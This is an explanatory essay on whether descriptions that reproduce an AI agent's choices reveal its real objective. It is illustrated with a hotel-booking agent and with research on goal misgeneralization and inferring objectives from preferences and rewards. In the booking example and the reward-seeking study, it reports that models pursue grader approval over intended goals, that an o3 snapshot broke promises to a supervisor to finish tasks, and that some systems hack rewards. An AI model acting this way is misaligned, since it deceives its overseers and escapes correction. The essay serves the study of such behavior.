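# Does a description that reproduces behavior reveal the underlying objective?

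## What would it take for a description to reveal an objective?

Goal attribution means explaining an agent's behavior by naming something it is trying to bring about. Economists attribute goals to firms and shoppers, biologists to animals, and researchers now to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers train a modern AI system until it scores well instead of programming its goals directly, so they then have to work out what it has come to pursue. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that no established method does this reliably. One approach is to describe the supposed goal in a few sentences of ordinary language, give the description to a second model, and check whether that model makes the same choices as the agent. If the choices match, the description may have captured the agent's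 goal, or it may only predict the agent's behavior well.

### The booking agent

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that books hotel rooms for business travelers. Its log holds 1,000 bookings. Each time, several hotels had rooms that met the traveler's requirements, hotel chain K had exactly one such room, that room was the cheapest, and the agent booked it. Human evaluators grade the bookings, and they grade by price. Three descriptions reproduce the whole log:

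- "books the cheapest suitable room" (the price description)
- "books chain K whenever it can" (the chain description)
- "books the room its evaluators will score highest" (the score description)

Another thousand bookings of the same kind would not rule out any of the three. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel case. If an automated judge favors long answers and no unbiased human ratings exist, collecting more of its verdicts makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased. The booking log lacks variety, and some kinds of variety help more than others.

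| New booking | Price description | Chain description | Score description |
|---|---|---|---|
| K again has the cheapest suitable room | K | K | K |
| An independent hotel undercuts K | Independent | K | Independent |
| K has no suitable room | Cheapest room | No prediction | Cheapest room |
| K is cheapest; the evaluators now grade comfort, the agent knows it, and a spa hotel is the most comfortable | K | K | Spa hotel |
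| The same, but the agent has not heard of the new grading | K | K | K |

Offering a cheaper independent hotel distinguishes loyalty to the chain from the other two objectives, but it doesn't distinguish price from score. To separate those two, the grading can be changed with the agent's knowledge, though this doesn't distinguish loyalty from price. The last row shows why the agent has to know. An agent that pursues its evaluators' approval acts on what it believes they reward, so a change it doesn't know about won't affect its behavior.

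A single booking can distinguish the three objectives if the prices are chosen carefully. Suppose K charges $120, an independent hotel charges $90 with everything included, and another hotel lists a room at $80 but adds a $30 fee at the desk. The agent knows about the fee and that the evaluators see only list prices. It should then book the independent hotel if its objective is the cheapest room, K if its objective is to book the chain, and the $80 listing if its objective is a high score. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "proxy-distinguishing" for situations in which pursuing a stand-in goal leads to different behavior than pursuing the true one. When such situations are rare in training, a system can pursue the wrong goal and still earn close to the best possible average score.

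Even a well-chosen case depends on an assumption about what the agent believes. An agent that wants the cheapest room but has a fixed belief that K is always cheapest will book K even when an independent hotel costs less, so it will look loyal to the chain. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block recounts Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach's general point that a desire by itself does not determine what anyone does. Someone who wants an ice cream cone will reach for one only if they know what it is and taking it does not conflict with something they want more.

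### Terms

A *goal description* states in ordinary language what an agent is trying to achieve or which principles it follows. The three sentences about the booking agent are examples. A *reproduction test* gives a goal description to a model and scores how often the model's outputs match the agent's. The model or rule that turns the description into outputs is the *executor*.

A reproduction score depends on the executor as well as the description, because the executor has to interpret the wording. It must decide whether a room with a shared bathroom is "suitable" and what "books chain K whenever it can" implies in a town without a K hotel. If it quietly falls back on the cheapest room, the chain description will get credit for cases its wording does not cover. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how large the executor's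 contribution can be. They took lists of plain-language principles, which a language model had drawn from records of preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and applied the same lists in two ways. In one, a language model read the list and picked an answer. In the other, a majority vote of the principles decided. The two methods picked the same answer only 73 percent of the time.

Here, an *objective* is a state of the agent that, together with its beliefs, causes and organizes its choices. It differs from the *training objective*, the score that training pushed the system to raise. If the developers trained the booking agent on its evaluators' grades, the training objective is the grade. But the agent may not pursue grades, since an agent devoted to low prices or to chain K would have earned full marks on the same bookings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning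 Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the gap with a maze in which training rewards an agent for reaching doors and every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward in training.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced a gap of this kind on purpose in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Then they taught both copies the preferences using identical data. The first copy went on to favor cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The cheese data fit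 both values about as well as the booking log fits both "cheap" and "chain K".

A *predictive surrogate* is a description that predicts an agent's behavior without stating its objective. If the booking agent is after low prices, the chain description is a surrogate that predicts perfectly as long as K stays cheapest. Even a surrogate that always predicts perfectly can be uninformative. Hubinger and colleagues observe that one can credit a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap, which fits everything it does. Some trained systems may likewise have no single objective, only a collection of habits, in which case every goal description of them would be a surrogate.

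### Four grades of agreement

The weakest form of agreement between a description and an agent is *agreement on the log*, where running the description through its executor returns the agent's recorded choices. All three booking descriptions achieve this.

*Agreement on every possible input* is a much stronger requirement. It covers the hotel with the hidden fee, the town without a K, the message announcing new grading rules, and every other request that anyone could send. No two of the booking descriptions agree on all of these, so at most one can match the agent throughout. But even a complete match would not determine what happens inside the agent. One agent might compare prices because it wants the lowest, and another because it wants high grades and believes that grades track price. If no message can change that belief, the two agents make the same booking on every request. Block argues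 similarly that two systems could match in all their actual and potential behavior while a difference in their inner processing makes one intelligent and the other not.

A stronger grade is *agreement under changes to inner states*. A description meets it if, together with an account of how its terms correspond to the agent's states, it also predicts what the agent does when someone alters those states. This requires statements like "given state *s* and input *i*, the agent outputs *o*", whereas agreement on inputs needs only statements like "given input *i*, the agent outputs *o*".

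Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example that can be checked by hand. A tiny neural network reports whether two statements are both true. It adds two inner values, *h*₁ and *h*₂, and answers "true" when the sum exceeds 1.8. It answers correctly on all four possible inputs. A natural account is that *h*₁ stores whether the first statement is true and *h*₂ stores whether the second is. One can test this by running the network on "false, true", which gives *h*₁ = −0.34 and *h*₂ = 0.94, and then replacing *h*₁ with 0.60, its value from a run on "true, true". If the account were right, the answer would change to "true". But the sum is only 1.54, so the answer stays "false". The account fails this test even though it matches the network's behavior on all four inputs.

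The test failed because each inner value mixes the two statements. When Geiger and colleagues rotate the pair of values by 20 degrees, so that each new coordinate carries one statement, the account correctly predicts the result of every such replacement. A verdict at this grade therefore always depends on a proposal about which inner states stand for which words in the description. A test may fail because either the description or that proposal is wrong.

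With larger systems, researchers often change inner states less precisely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied a version of the score description, the hypothesis that a language model pursues the judgment of its grader, the automated process that scores it in training. They altered the model's beliefs by training it further on invented documents, because a capable model may disbelieve a prompt about what the grader rewards or recognize it as a test. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the company's leadership wants honesty, and another learned the opposite. Both copies then had to choose whether to break an explicit promise to a supervisor in order to finish a task. For a late training snapshot of OpenAI's o3 model, from a run without safety training, the copy that believed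 the grader rewards task completion broke the promise 87 percent of the time, and the other copy did so 9 percent of the time. The gap was much smaller for an earlier snapshot, at 40 percent versus 24 percent.

Højmark and colleagues used opposed preferences in the documents because, in preliminary experiments that changed beliefs about one authority at a time, models carried the belief over to others. A model trained to please the company's leadership, on learning that European law favored a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must favor it too. The booking agent could make the same mistake. If it is told only that evaluators now reward comfort, an agent whose sole objective is to please travelers may infer that travelers want comfort. The test must therefore also tell it that travelers still want low prices.

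*Agreement in the causes of the behavior* requires the state named in the description to play the role the description gives it. This can fail even when the description correctly predicts the effects of internal changes. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another when they differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". A simple model with one variable, for whether the first word implies the second, predicted the result of every internal replacement they tried. But on closer inspection, that part of the network held the two words side by side rather than a variable for whether one implied the other. Similarly, an agent may track its evaluators' approval because approval is its objective, or because approval protects it from modification and so serves another objective. Højmark and colleagues state that their measure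 does not distinguish between these cases.

A reproduction test checks whether a description agrees with the log. Scoring the description on held-out cases also supports forecasts for new cases from the same source, but a held-out booking in which K is cheapest cannot distinguish the three descriptions any better than the other bookings did. For someone who accepts Milton Friedman's "as if" defense of economic theory, by which good predictions excuse false assumptions, predictive accuracy may be all one should ask for. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) holds that goal-directedness only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. If so, there may be little to find at the deepest grade.

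The test can also penalize a description that gives the correct objective. Suppose the agent does want the cheapest room but sometimes misreads a price in a foreign currency. The price description is then right about the objective but loses points, while a clumsy description that lists the currency mistakes scores higher. Arghal and colleagues warn that limited ability can be mistaken for the absence of a goal in this way.

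### What depends on the difference

Knowing an agent's objective matters most immediately for predicting what it will do in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports an agent that was trained to collect coins in a video game but learned to run to the right. In new situations, it could still get through the levels but no longer pursued the coins. An agent that keeps working toward the wrong goal can do more damage than one that stops working.

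Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its choices in a changed environment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and wants the best average outcome. Its records also include each patient's blood pressure. The paper constructs two sets of beliefs the AI might have that both fit the records exactly. If patients are then given a second drug that fixes their blood pressure, the equations give average outcomes for the two treatments of 0.2 and 0.8 under the first set of beliefs, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the second, so the same goal and history can lead to opposite prescriptions. The paper also proves that past behavior sometimes does rule out particular choices in a changed environment, provided the agent is competent and understands the effects of its actions where it was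 observed.

Correction depends on the objective even more directly. Suppose the developers suspect the booking agent of favoring chain K, so they retrain it on bookings where independent hotels are cheaper, still grading it by price. If the agent's objective is to book K, it now earns poor grades, and training can penalize the preference. If its objective is to get good grades, it books the independents, earns full marks and is left unchanged. Højmark and colleagues expect this difficulty with any model that anticipates its grader well, because training it on a wider range of cases still gives no opportunity to penalize the strategy. Such a model may also learn only what is rewarded in one more setting, which might not change how it handles bookings that nobody grades.

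An agent's objective also affects what one can accurately tell other people about it. "Our agent looks for the lowest price" is true of an agent with that objective. If the agent instead pursues high grades, the statement describes only its behavior while the evaluators care about price, and a traveler who relies on the agent should probably know that. Alarming claims need the same care. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* discusses reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. Observers often infer a motive directly from the cheating, but a log of hacked tests is compatible with either a coherent desire for reward or a patchwork of habits fitted to the training tasks. A system with the desire might look for inventive ways to get reward as its abilities grow, whereas a system with the habits is less likely to pursue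 an unfamiliar strategy competently.

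## How are goals written down from behavior, and what does the score measure?

Someone had to think up the three descriptions of the booking agent. When there are thousands of records and no obvious candidates, researchers have a language model propose descriptions and keep the ones that best reproduce the recorded choices. The records are usually pairwise preference data, where each record contains a request to a chatbot, two answers, and a mark for the answer that a person or a model preferred. Developers train chatbots on large numbers of these records, which don't include reasons for the choices. The agent here is whoever made the choices, often a crowd of human annotators.

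### From choices to principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) treats the task as compression. Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges answers by a written list of principles, called the constitution. The inverse problem is to find such a list from the judgments, specifically the list *c* that maximizes agreement(*P*, *M*(*c*)) subject to |*c*| ≤ *n*, where *P* is the recorded choices, *M*(*c*) is the choices a language model *M* makes with the list in its prompt, and *n* is the maximum number of principles.

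The search has five steps. First, a language model looks at each pair of answers, with the preferred one marked, and proposes several principles that would explain the preference, such as "select the more polite output". Many of these principles are nearly identical, so a clustering algorithm groups them by meaning, and the program then keeps one at random from each group. In the fourth step, a model uses each remaining principle to judge every pair, voting for the first answer, the second answer, or neither if the principle is not relevant. The last step discards principles that do not help or that are relevant to fewer than 10 percent of the pairs, and ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes. The top few, usually five, become the constitution. An executor then reads the whole list and picks an answer in each pair.

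The method can find the right rules when they are simple. Findeis and colleagues invented an annotator who prefers cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon to raspberry ice cream, and generated ten choices from each rule. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to pick the better answer without the extracted principles, its picks matched 38 percent of the 30. With the principles in its prompt, they matched 87 percent. The principles were often close to the original rules.

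Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, ran the same procedure on real records, which are messier. One of the resulting principles was "Select the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq", a hot sauce. The model based it on one pair about hot sauce and made it too specific to that pair. Later steps can discard such a principle but never rewrite it.

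When Findeis and colleagues replaced the voting and filtering steps with a random draw from the clustered principles in one of the harder experiments, agreement fell from 66 to 41 percent, below the 50 percent expected by chance. Voting and filtering select principles by how well they predict the annotators' choices, and no step checks whether the annotators had those principles in mind. On AlpacaEval, a dataset of human preferences between answers to instructions, three of six runs produced principles favoring verbose or redundant answers, while one constitution for the same dataset contained a principle favoring concise answers. Findeis and colleagues doubt that the annotators consciously followed a rule to prefer verbosity, and do not claim that any extracted principle caused the choices it predicts.

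### What the score counts

*Reconstruction accuracy* is the fraction of recorded choices that the executor reproduces. If *y*ᵢ is the preferred answer in pair *i* and *ŷ*ᵢ is the executor's pick, the accuracy over *n* pairs is (1/*n*) Σ 1[*ŷ*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ], where the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Random guessing between the two answers scores 50 percent on average.

Clifford and colleagues, including Findeis, measured this accuracy on a larger scale. They tested six language models on each of three datasets, for 18 combinations: AlpacaEval, conversations on values and controversial topics from the PRISM project, and public votes from the website Chatbot Arena. In each combination, the model proposed principles and voted on the training pairs. A greedy procedure then built a list of 30 principles, adding at each step the one that most improved a majority vote on the training pairs.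 Several executors then applied the same list to pairs not used in the search.

A language model given the list of principles recovered 64.5 percent of the held-out choices on average, and a majority vote of the principles recovered 60.7 percent. Because the two methods agreed on 73 percent of pairs, these averages imply that both were right on only about 49 percent. The language model alone was right on another 15 percent, the majority vote alone was right on 11 percent, and both were wrong on the rest. A large part of what the constitution gets right therefore depends on the method used to apply it.

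The drop in accuracy from training pairs to new pairs supports the same conclusion. The majority vote fell from 69.5 to 60.7 percent, as expected of a rule tuned to the training pairs. The language model fell only from 66.4 to 64.5 percent, probably because much of its accuracy never came from the principles, so their worse fit on new pairs affected it less. Clifford and colleagues also trained a learned combination rule on the votes to see whether weighing the principles better would close the gap. It reached 61.3 percent, hardly better than counting votes. They conclude that the language model adds a policy of its own, which determines which principles matter and brings in criteria that the list omits.

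In one of the 18 combinations, AlpacaEval with the model DeepSeek v3.1, at least half of the 30 principles applied to none of the held-out pairs. The language model still scored 68 percent with that list in its prompt.

Even the majority vote depends partly on judgment, because a language model casts the votes. When two different models both considered a principle relevant to a pair of answers, they agreed 72 percent of the time on which answer it favored. When one model voted twice on the same question, its votes matched about 80 percent of the time. The prompt also told the voters to pick the answer that "fits better overall" when uncertain, which leaves room for the model's own preferences.

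Clearer principles help somewhat. Clifford and colleagues had a model rewrite weak principles after seeing where they failed, and it replaced ones like "uses more specific and professional language" with principles that had explicit exceptions. The majority vote then reached 64.6 percent accuracy, compared with 65.5 percent for the language model, and agreement between the two rose to 78 percent. The clearer text left the executor less to decide, but it raised the language model's accuracy by only one point.

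Lists with about the same score often differ in content, which we wouldn't expect if the score measured how close a list comes to the annotators' real reasons. On PRISM, a list produced by DeepSeek v3.1 scored 65.7 percent on held-out pairs, and one from GPT-4o mini scored 66.0 percent. DeepSeek's list favored answers that attend to relationships, show understanding of the user's concern and stay in character. GPT-4o mini's list favored answers that invite the user to elaborate, offer practical advice on cash flow, and avoid "mentioning previous recipe failures".

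This comparison changes the executor along with the list, so the near-tie might come from the two models having similar preferences. A comparison that uses the same models throughout avoids this problem. When Clifford and colleagues chose principles for their individual performance instead of for how well they worked together, the lists were full of near-duplicates. The language model scored 64.1 percent with these lists and 64.5 percent with the more varied ones, so the score hardly reflects how repetitive a list is.

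### Explaining a reward signal

Records of preferences contain only choices. A developer who has trained a model also has the reward function and, often, snapshots of the model from different points in training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) use both in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*. The reward function is often another neural network, which takes an answer and outputs a number without explanation. Their system, Obj-Disco, tries to approximate that number with a weighted combination of a few plain-language objectives, such as "increase response length and verbosity". A language model scores every answer from 0 to 1 on each objective, and a simple statistical fit sets the weights.

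Obj-Disco finds objectives one at a time. Suppose the reward model gives an answer a reward of 0.9, and the objectives found so far account for 0.5. The unexplained 0.4 is the residual. The system looks for prompts where the squared residual, averaged over the snapshots, is largest. It gives a language model the answers that successive snapshots produced for those prompts, and the language model proposes trends that run through them. The system selects the proposal that most reduces the overall error. It accepts this new objective only if several judge models score answers consistently from its wording and the average score follows a simple curve over training. It then recomputes the residuals and searches again.

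The snapshots help because they show which behaviors training changed and which the model had from the start. When Chen and colleagues gave the system only the first and last snapshots, its descriptions often fitted worse and were more repetitive.

Chen and colleagues report that Obj-Disco consistently captures over 90 percent of reward behavior. To calculate this figure, they train a fresh copy of the model on the discovered objectives, measure how much of the original reward it earns, and divide that by what a model trained directly on the original reward earns. The executor here is an entire training run. The ratio compares average rewards rather than counting matching answers, and it can exceed 1.

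Two models can earn similar rewards with noticeably different answers. Chen and colleagues showed human participants an answer from the original trained model next to four candidates and asked which behaved most like it. Participants picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's objectives 35.6 percent of the time, but random picking would have given 25 percent. They picked each of the alternatives less often, including the untrained base model at 20.6 percent.

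A description can also have a high ratio and still omit an important objective. In a case study, Chen and colleagues trained a chatbot on a public reward model for helpfulness. One run of Obj-Disco gave a weight of 0.35 to more specific practical advice, 0.27 to longer answers, and 0.08 to "increase permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts". A description without that last item would probably score only slightly lower, though it is the item a safety team would most want to see. Obj-Disco returned some kind of misaligned objective in 58.8 percent of 34 runs. A simpler method, in which a language model guessed the objectives from a random sample, never returned one.

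Chen and colleagues describe Obj-Disco's aim as finding the objectives the model has learned, but its search reduces the distance to the reward function used in training, and the two can differ. Suppose the booking agent's evaluators graded each booking by price, and early snapshots sometimes booked more expensive rooms at other hotels. "Books the cheapest room" would explain the grades almost perfectly. "Books chain K" would explain them less well, because it groups all the other hotels together even though their grades differ with their prices. Obj-Disco would therefore choose price even if the finished agent's only objective was to book chain K, because the grades don't depend on the agent's objective.

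The model's behavior does affect the result through the snapshots. They determine which answers the system examines, and an objective fails the second check if its score moves erratically during training. The result therefore describes the training objective over the kinds of answers the model gave during training. This is the right target for learning what a reward function encourages, but it is indirect evidence of what the model now pursues. It gives no information about anything the model already pursued before this training began.

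### Numbers in place of sentences

Other researchers fit a formula directly to a model's choices to estimate how much weight the model gives to each of a few things it might care about. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, borrowed such a formula from research on politeness. It describes how a speaker weighs being informative, being kind, and appearing to be a certain sort of person, for example when a friend who has baked a bad cake asks how it tasted. The team fitted these weights to language models' choices among eight possible replies and tracked them through training. The weights shifted most in the first quarter of training. Their final values seemed to depend more on the starting model than on the feedback data or training method, which is a further reason not to infer a model's goals from its reward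 function.

A fit of this kind must also account for the model's beliefs, as the example of the agent with a fixed belief about hotel prices showed. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for their beliefs. They gave four language models descriptions of patients in four medical domains, including diabetes and childhood fever. For each patient, they asked how likely the illness was and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out, or defer.

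The formula assigns a penalty to each false alarm, missed illness and deferral. Suppose these are 1, 4 and 0.5. Diagnosing the illness then has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of illness, ruling it out has 4*p*, and deferring has 0.5. At *p* = 0.1, ruling it out has the lowest expected penalty, 0.4. At *p* = 0.3, deferring has the lowest, since diagnosing has 0.7 and ruling it out has 1.2. At *p* = 0.6, diagnosing has the lowest, 0.4. Yamin and colleagues work backward from a model's decisions to the penalties that make those decisions most probable. They assume that the model picks actions with higher expected penalties less often, but still sometimes picks them. Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, because doubling all of them along with the assumed randomness of the choices leaves every prediction unchanged.

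With the fitted costs, the lowest-cost action matched the model's actual decision in 61 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model. With the costs the models stated when asked, the match was 24 to 60 percent. The fitted costs are clearly the better predictor, but some of their matches are easy to get. Some models deferred almost every time in certain domains, and the fit reproduces this by setting the deferral cost near zero. In those cases, simply noting that the model nearly always defers would predict its decisions about as well.

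Another result makes it harder to read the costs as the model's objective. Yamin and colleagues added the probability a model had reported for a patient to the decision prompt. For GPT-5 with a high reasoning setting, the match between costs and decisions rose from 75 to 100 percent, but the best-fitting costs changed. Across models, the fitted cost of deferral rose. An agent with a settled view of how bad each error is should not revise that view when told its own probability estimate. Either the costs changed with the wording of the prompt, or the reported probability was not the belief behind the original decisions. The team found that random noise in the reported probabilities barely affects the fitted costs, but this check does not address a consistent gap between the probability a model reports and the one it acts on.

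Yamin and colleagues also used the costs to make forecasts. When they told a model which costs to use, the predicted benefit correlated with the actual benefit at 0.56. When they supplied accurate probabilities and assumed the costs would stay the same, the correlation was −0.26, so the forecast had no value. The correlation rose to 0.75 after they refitted the costs to the new decisions, but this requires having seen those decisions. They say their method describes observable behavior, not the mechanisms that produce it.

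A fit that returns one set of weights also fails to show how many others would have done nearly as well, and different reward functions can lead to exactly the same policy. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) instead uses a probability distribution over reward functions. Bou, Patel and colleagues trained language models to write less toxic text, using a classifier's toxicity rating as the reward, and then tried to infer that reward from the outputs. For each prompt, they paired a text *o*⁺ from the trained model with a text *o*⁻ from the original one. A fixed encoder turns any text *o* into a list of numbers φ(*o*), and each candidate reward is a weighted sum of them, θ·φ(*o*). The probability that *o*⁺ counts as better is σ(αθ·(φ(*o*⁺) − φ(*o*⁻))), where α is a fixed scale and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The distribution for each weight starts centered on zero, and the analysis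 shifts probability toward weights that make the observed pairs likely.

Bou and colleagues fed in the pairs in five rounds, and the distribution narrowed with each. The five rounds gave a far narrower distribution than a single pass but similar accuracy, so accuracy alone would not have shown the difference. The difference also affected training. A model trained on the reward inferred after one round learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive, broken-off text. Rewards from the later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the original classifier did.

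A narrow distribution rules out alternatives only within the family of rewards considered. If the true reward is not a weighted sum of those features, more data will usually concentrate the distribution on the closest weighted sum. Bou and colleagues acknowledge that linear rewards are restrictive. They also measure success with the same classifier they used for training. Like Obj-Disco, their method can recover a usable stand-in for the training objective, but does not establish whether the trained model pursues that objective.

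### How much of a score belongs to the text

The numerical methods also have an executor, but it is a formula that anyone can inspect. When the executor is a language model applying a list of principles, its contribution has to be measured by experiment. The natural control is to run the same model with no principles or with irrelevant ones. Clifford and colleagues report no such run, but two other teams do. The first four rows below come from Findeis and colleagues, who removed the principles. The last two come from Henneking and Beger, who replaced them with unrelated ones, such as a preference for cats over dogs.

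| Choices to reproduce | Control | With extracted principles | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, GPT-4o as executor | 72.6% | 68.5% | −4.1 |
| AlpacaEval with every label reversed, GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | +39.5 |
| AlpacaEval with every label reversed, GPT-3.5 | 35.9% | 39.5% | +3.6 |
| Invented tastes (cats, green, lemon), GPT-3.5 | 37.8% | 86.7% | +48.9 |
| Human preferences for harmless answers | 56.6% | 60.65% | +4.05 |
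| Answers rewritten to follow known principles | 62.5% | 92.0% | +29.5 |

The written principles contribute little to reproducing ordinary human preferences. GPT-4o reproduced AlpacaEval preferences slightly better without any principles, presumably because its training had already taught it what people tend to like, so the 68.5 percent score can be attributed entirely to the executor. On the harmlessness data, the extracted list scored 10.65 points above chance, but the executor scored 6.6 points above chance when given text about cats instead. That leaves about four points, or two fifths of the gain, for the list, and with 500 test pairs some of that could be sampling noise.

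The text can help much more when the choices contradict the executor's default preferences. Reversing every label in AlpacaEval creates an annotator who prefers the answers most people reject. On these reversed labels, the principles raised GPT-4o's score by almost 40 points, but the same lists raised GPT-3.5's by fewer than four. How much the text contributes therefore depends on whether the executor can follow it against its own default preferences.

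Even the 40 points need careful interpretation. Always picking the opposite of GPT-4o's usual choice scores 72.3 percent on the reversed data, better than GPT-4o does with the principles. Findeis and colleagues suspect that a few contrary principles may have a similar effect by putting the model into an opposite persona, so that it also reverses its choices on pairs that no principle covers. If so, the list's general direction matters more than its particular wording. The evidence is clearer for the invented tastes, where GPT-3.5 reached 87 percent with the principles, far above what its own taste or the reverse of it (62 percent) would score. The content of the text must therefore be responsible for much of the gain. However, this test used the same 30 choices from which the principles came.

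The 64.5 percent score in the 18 combinations can be broken down only roughly. It is 14.5 points above chance, and a majority vote over the same principles achieves 10.7 of those points. The other 3.8 come from how the language model weighs the principles and from whatever it adds. The 10.7 points are an upper estimate of the text's share under majority voting, because they also reflect the voting models' own preferences.

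## If a theory predicts well, do its false assumptions matter?

A reproduction test measures how well a description predicts behavior, and economists have argued since the 1950s over whether a theory that predicts well has to be true in any other respect. In their standard theory, firms choose prices and output to make as much profit as they can. When researchers in the 1930s and 1940s asked managers how they decided, many described simpler rules, such as charging average cost plus a margin. Critics took these answers as evidence against the theory. Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, replied that asking managers was about as useful as asking people in their eighties why they have lived so long. He argued that economists should check whether markets behave as the theory predicts.

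### Leaves, billiard players and firms

Friedman introduces "as if" claims with a ball dropped from a roof. The formula for its fall, *s* = ½*gt*², holds for a body in a vacuum, where air pressure is zero, but the pressure around the ball is about 15 pounds per square inch. The only way to tell whether 15 is close enough to zero is to test the formula. Its predictions are accurate for the ball but badly wrong for a feather, so of the two, only the ball falls as if in a vacuum.

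Friedman then supposes that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each one sought the most sunlight it could get, knew the relevant physics and could move at once to any free position. This hypothesis correctly predicts that leaves grow more densely on a tree's south side, and that the difference shrinks or disappears where something shades that side. Leaves do not seek sunlight, know physics or move about, but Friedman sees no reason to reject the hypothesis on those grounds, because it concerns only their density.

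Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage first used the example of an expert billiard player in a 1948 paper. We can predict the expert's shots by assuming that the player knows the equations of motion, measures the angles by eye and calculates instantly. Nobody believes that players do this, but the assumption predicts well because anyone who couldn't reach roughly the same result wouldn't be an expert.

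Friedman argues that firms similarly behave as if they knew their costs and the demand for their products, and expanded each activity until the last unit added as much to cost as to revenue. Habit or chance may actually drive their decisions. But firms whose decisions happen to bring high returns will grow while others lose resources, so the firms that remain will tend to act as if they were maximizing returns. Friedman considers the theory's long record of use without contradiction even stronger evidence, though he admits that this record is hard to document.

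An as-if claim is also compact. "Leaves seek sunlight" replaces a long list of rules for cases such as trees in level fields and trees on northern slopes. Similarly, describing an agent as one that "books the cheapest suitable room" replaces a separate rule for every combination of hotels. Friedman accepts that someone still has to apply the compact statement, and that no set of instructions for doing so is complete. For example, a chalk mark counts as a line to an economist drawing a demand curve but as a solid to a chalk manufacturer. In a reproduction test, the executor makes judgments of this kind.

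Friedman does not lay out his argument step by step. The philosopher Daniel Hausman reconstructs it in an essay reprinted in *The Philosophy of Economics* (Hausman, 2007). With one unstated premise added as the third line, it runs:

1. A good hypothesis predicts well within the class of phenomena it is designed to explain.
2. So the only test of a hypothesis is how well it predicts within that class.
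3. The assumptions of a hypothesis concern matters outside that class, such as how managers think.
4. So the truth or falsity of the assumptions is irrelevant to whether the hypothesis is good.

The first line is narrower than most philosophies of science that put prediction first. In those, all of a theory's observable predictions usually count, including predictions about what managers say in surveys. Van Fraassen also counts them all, and has a different reason for not believing in unobservables.

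### Objections, premise by premise

Hausman accepts the first premise for the sake of argument but denies that the second follows from it. A good used car drives safely, economically and comfortably, but that doesn't make a road test the only way to judge one, or make what a mechanic learns under the hood irrelevant. A buyer who could observe the car's entire future performance wouldn't need to look at the engine. But a road test covers only a small sample of that performance, and the engine gives evidence about the rest. Similarly, people need theories mostly for cases they haven't yet checked. Looking at a theory's assumptions helps most when someone puts it to a new use or tries to repair it after a failure.

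Hausman accepts that some defects are harmless, such as a broken air conditioner in Alaska, and that a long record of good performance makes inspection less urgent. The booking agent's log is such a record, but its 1,000 bookings are all alike, so it is evidence only of how the agent handles bookings of that kind.

One of Friedman's own examples supports Hausman. Friedman expects that an economist could predict how a permanent tax increase would affect cigarette prices by treating cigarette companies as perfect competitors, which sell an identical product and cannot influence its price. The same model would have failed for price controls in the Second World War. Costs presumably rose while the legal price stayed fixed, so perfect competitors would have produced less, but cigarette production increased substantially. Friedman thinks the companies wanted to protect their brands and market shares,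 especially since a tax on excess profits meant that the government bore much of the cost. He says economists would doubtless have recognized the problem in advance, but they would have needed to know about the brands and what the companies wanted, which the as-if model leaves out. Friedman says that a hypothesis includes a statement of where it works and that experience improves this statement. That is true, but someone relying on the hypothesis would like to know its limits before it fails.

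The economist Paul Samuelson attacked the third premise at a meeting of the American Economic Association in 1962. He argued that a theory implies its own assumptions, so a false assumption is itself a failed prediction. If the theory of the firm implies that managers compare the cost and revenue of the last unit, and they do not, then the theory is wrong about managers. An economist may keep the part that correctly describes markets, but its success does not vindicate the rest. Samuelson called Friedman's contrary position the "F-twist". He allowed that the F-twist might misrepresent what Friedman intended (Hoover 2004, *Milton Friedman's Stance*).

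Friedman could answer that the theory is not meant to predict what it gets wrong about managers. But he also says that the line between assumptions and predictions depends on the user's purpose. His example is basing-point pricing, in which sellers in different towns all calculate delivery charges from the same location. An economist who wants to predict when this practice will appear can assume that firms seek high returns by any means, including collusion. A prosecutor who has to establish whether the firms conspired is trying to predict their intentions, and can use letters and memorandums as evidence.

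Someone who wants to know an AI agent's objective is in the prosecutor's position. A travel manager who only needs to forecast next week's bookings can assume for convenience that the agent wants low prices. But when the question is whether the agent wants low prices, that assumption becomes the hypothesis under test, so the third premise is false. Friedman writes that success for the economist's purpose does not guarantee success for the prosecutor's. It adds some confidence, and how much depends on how closely related the two purposes are.

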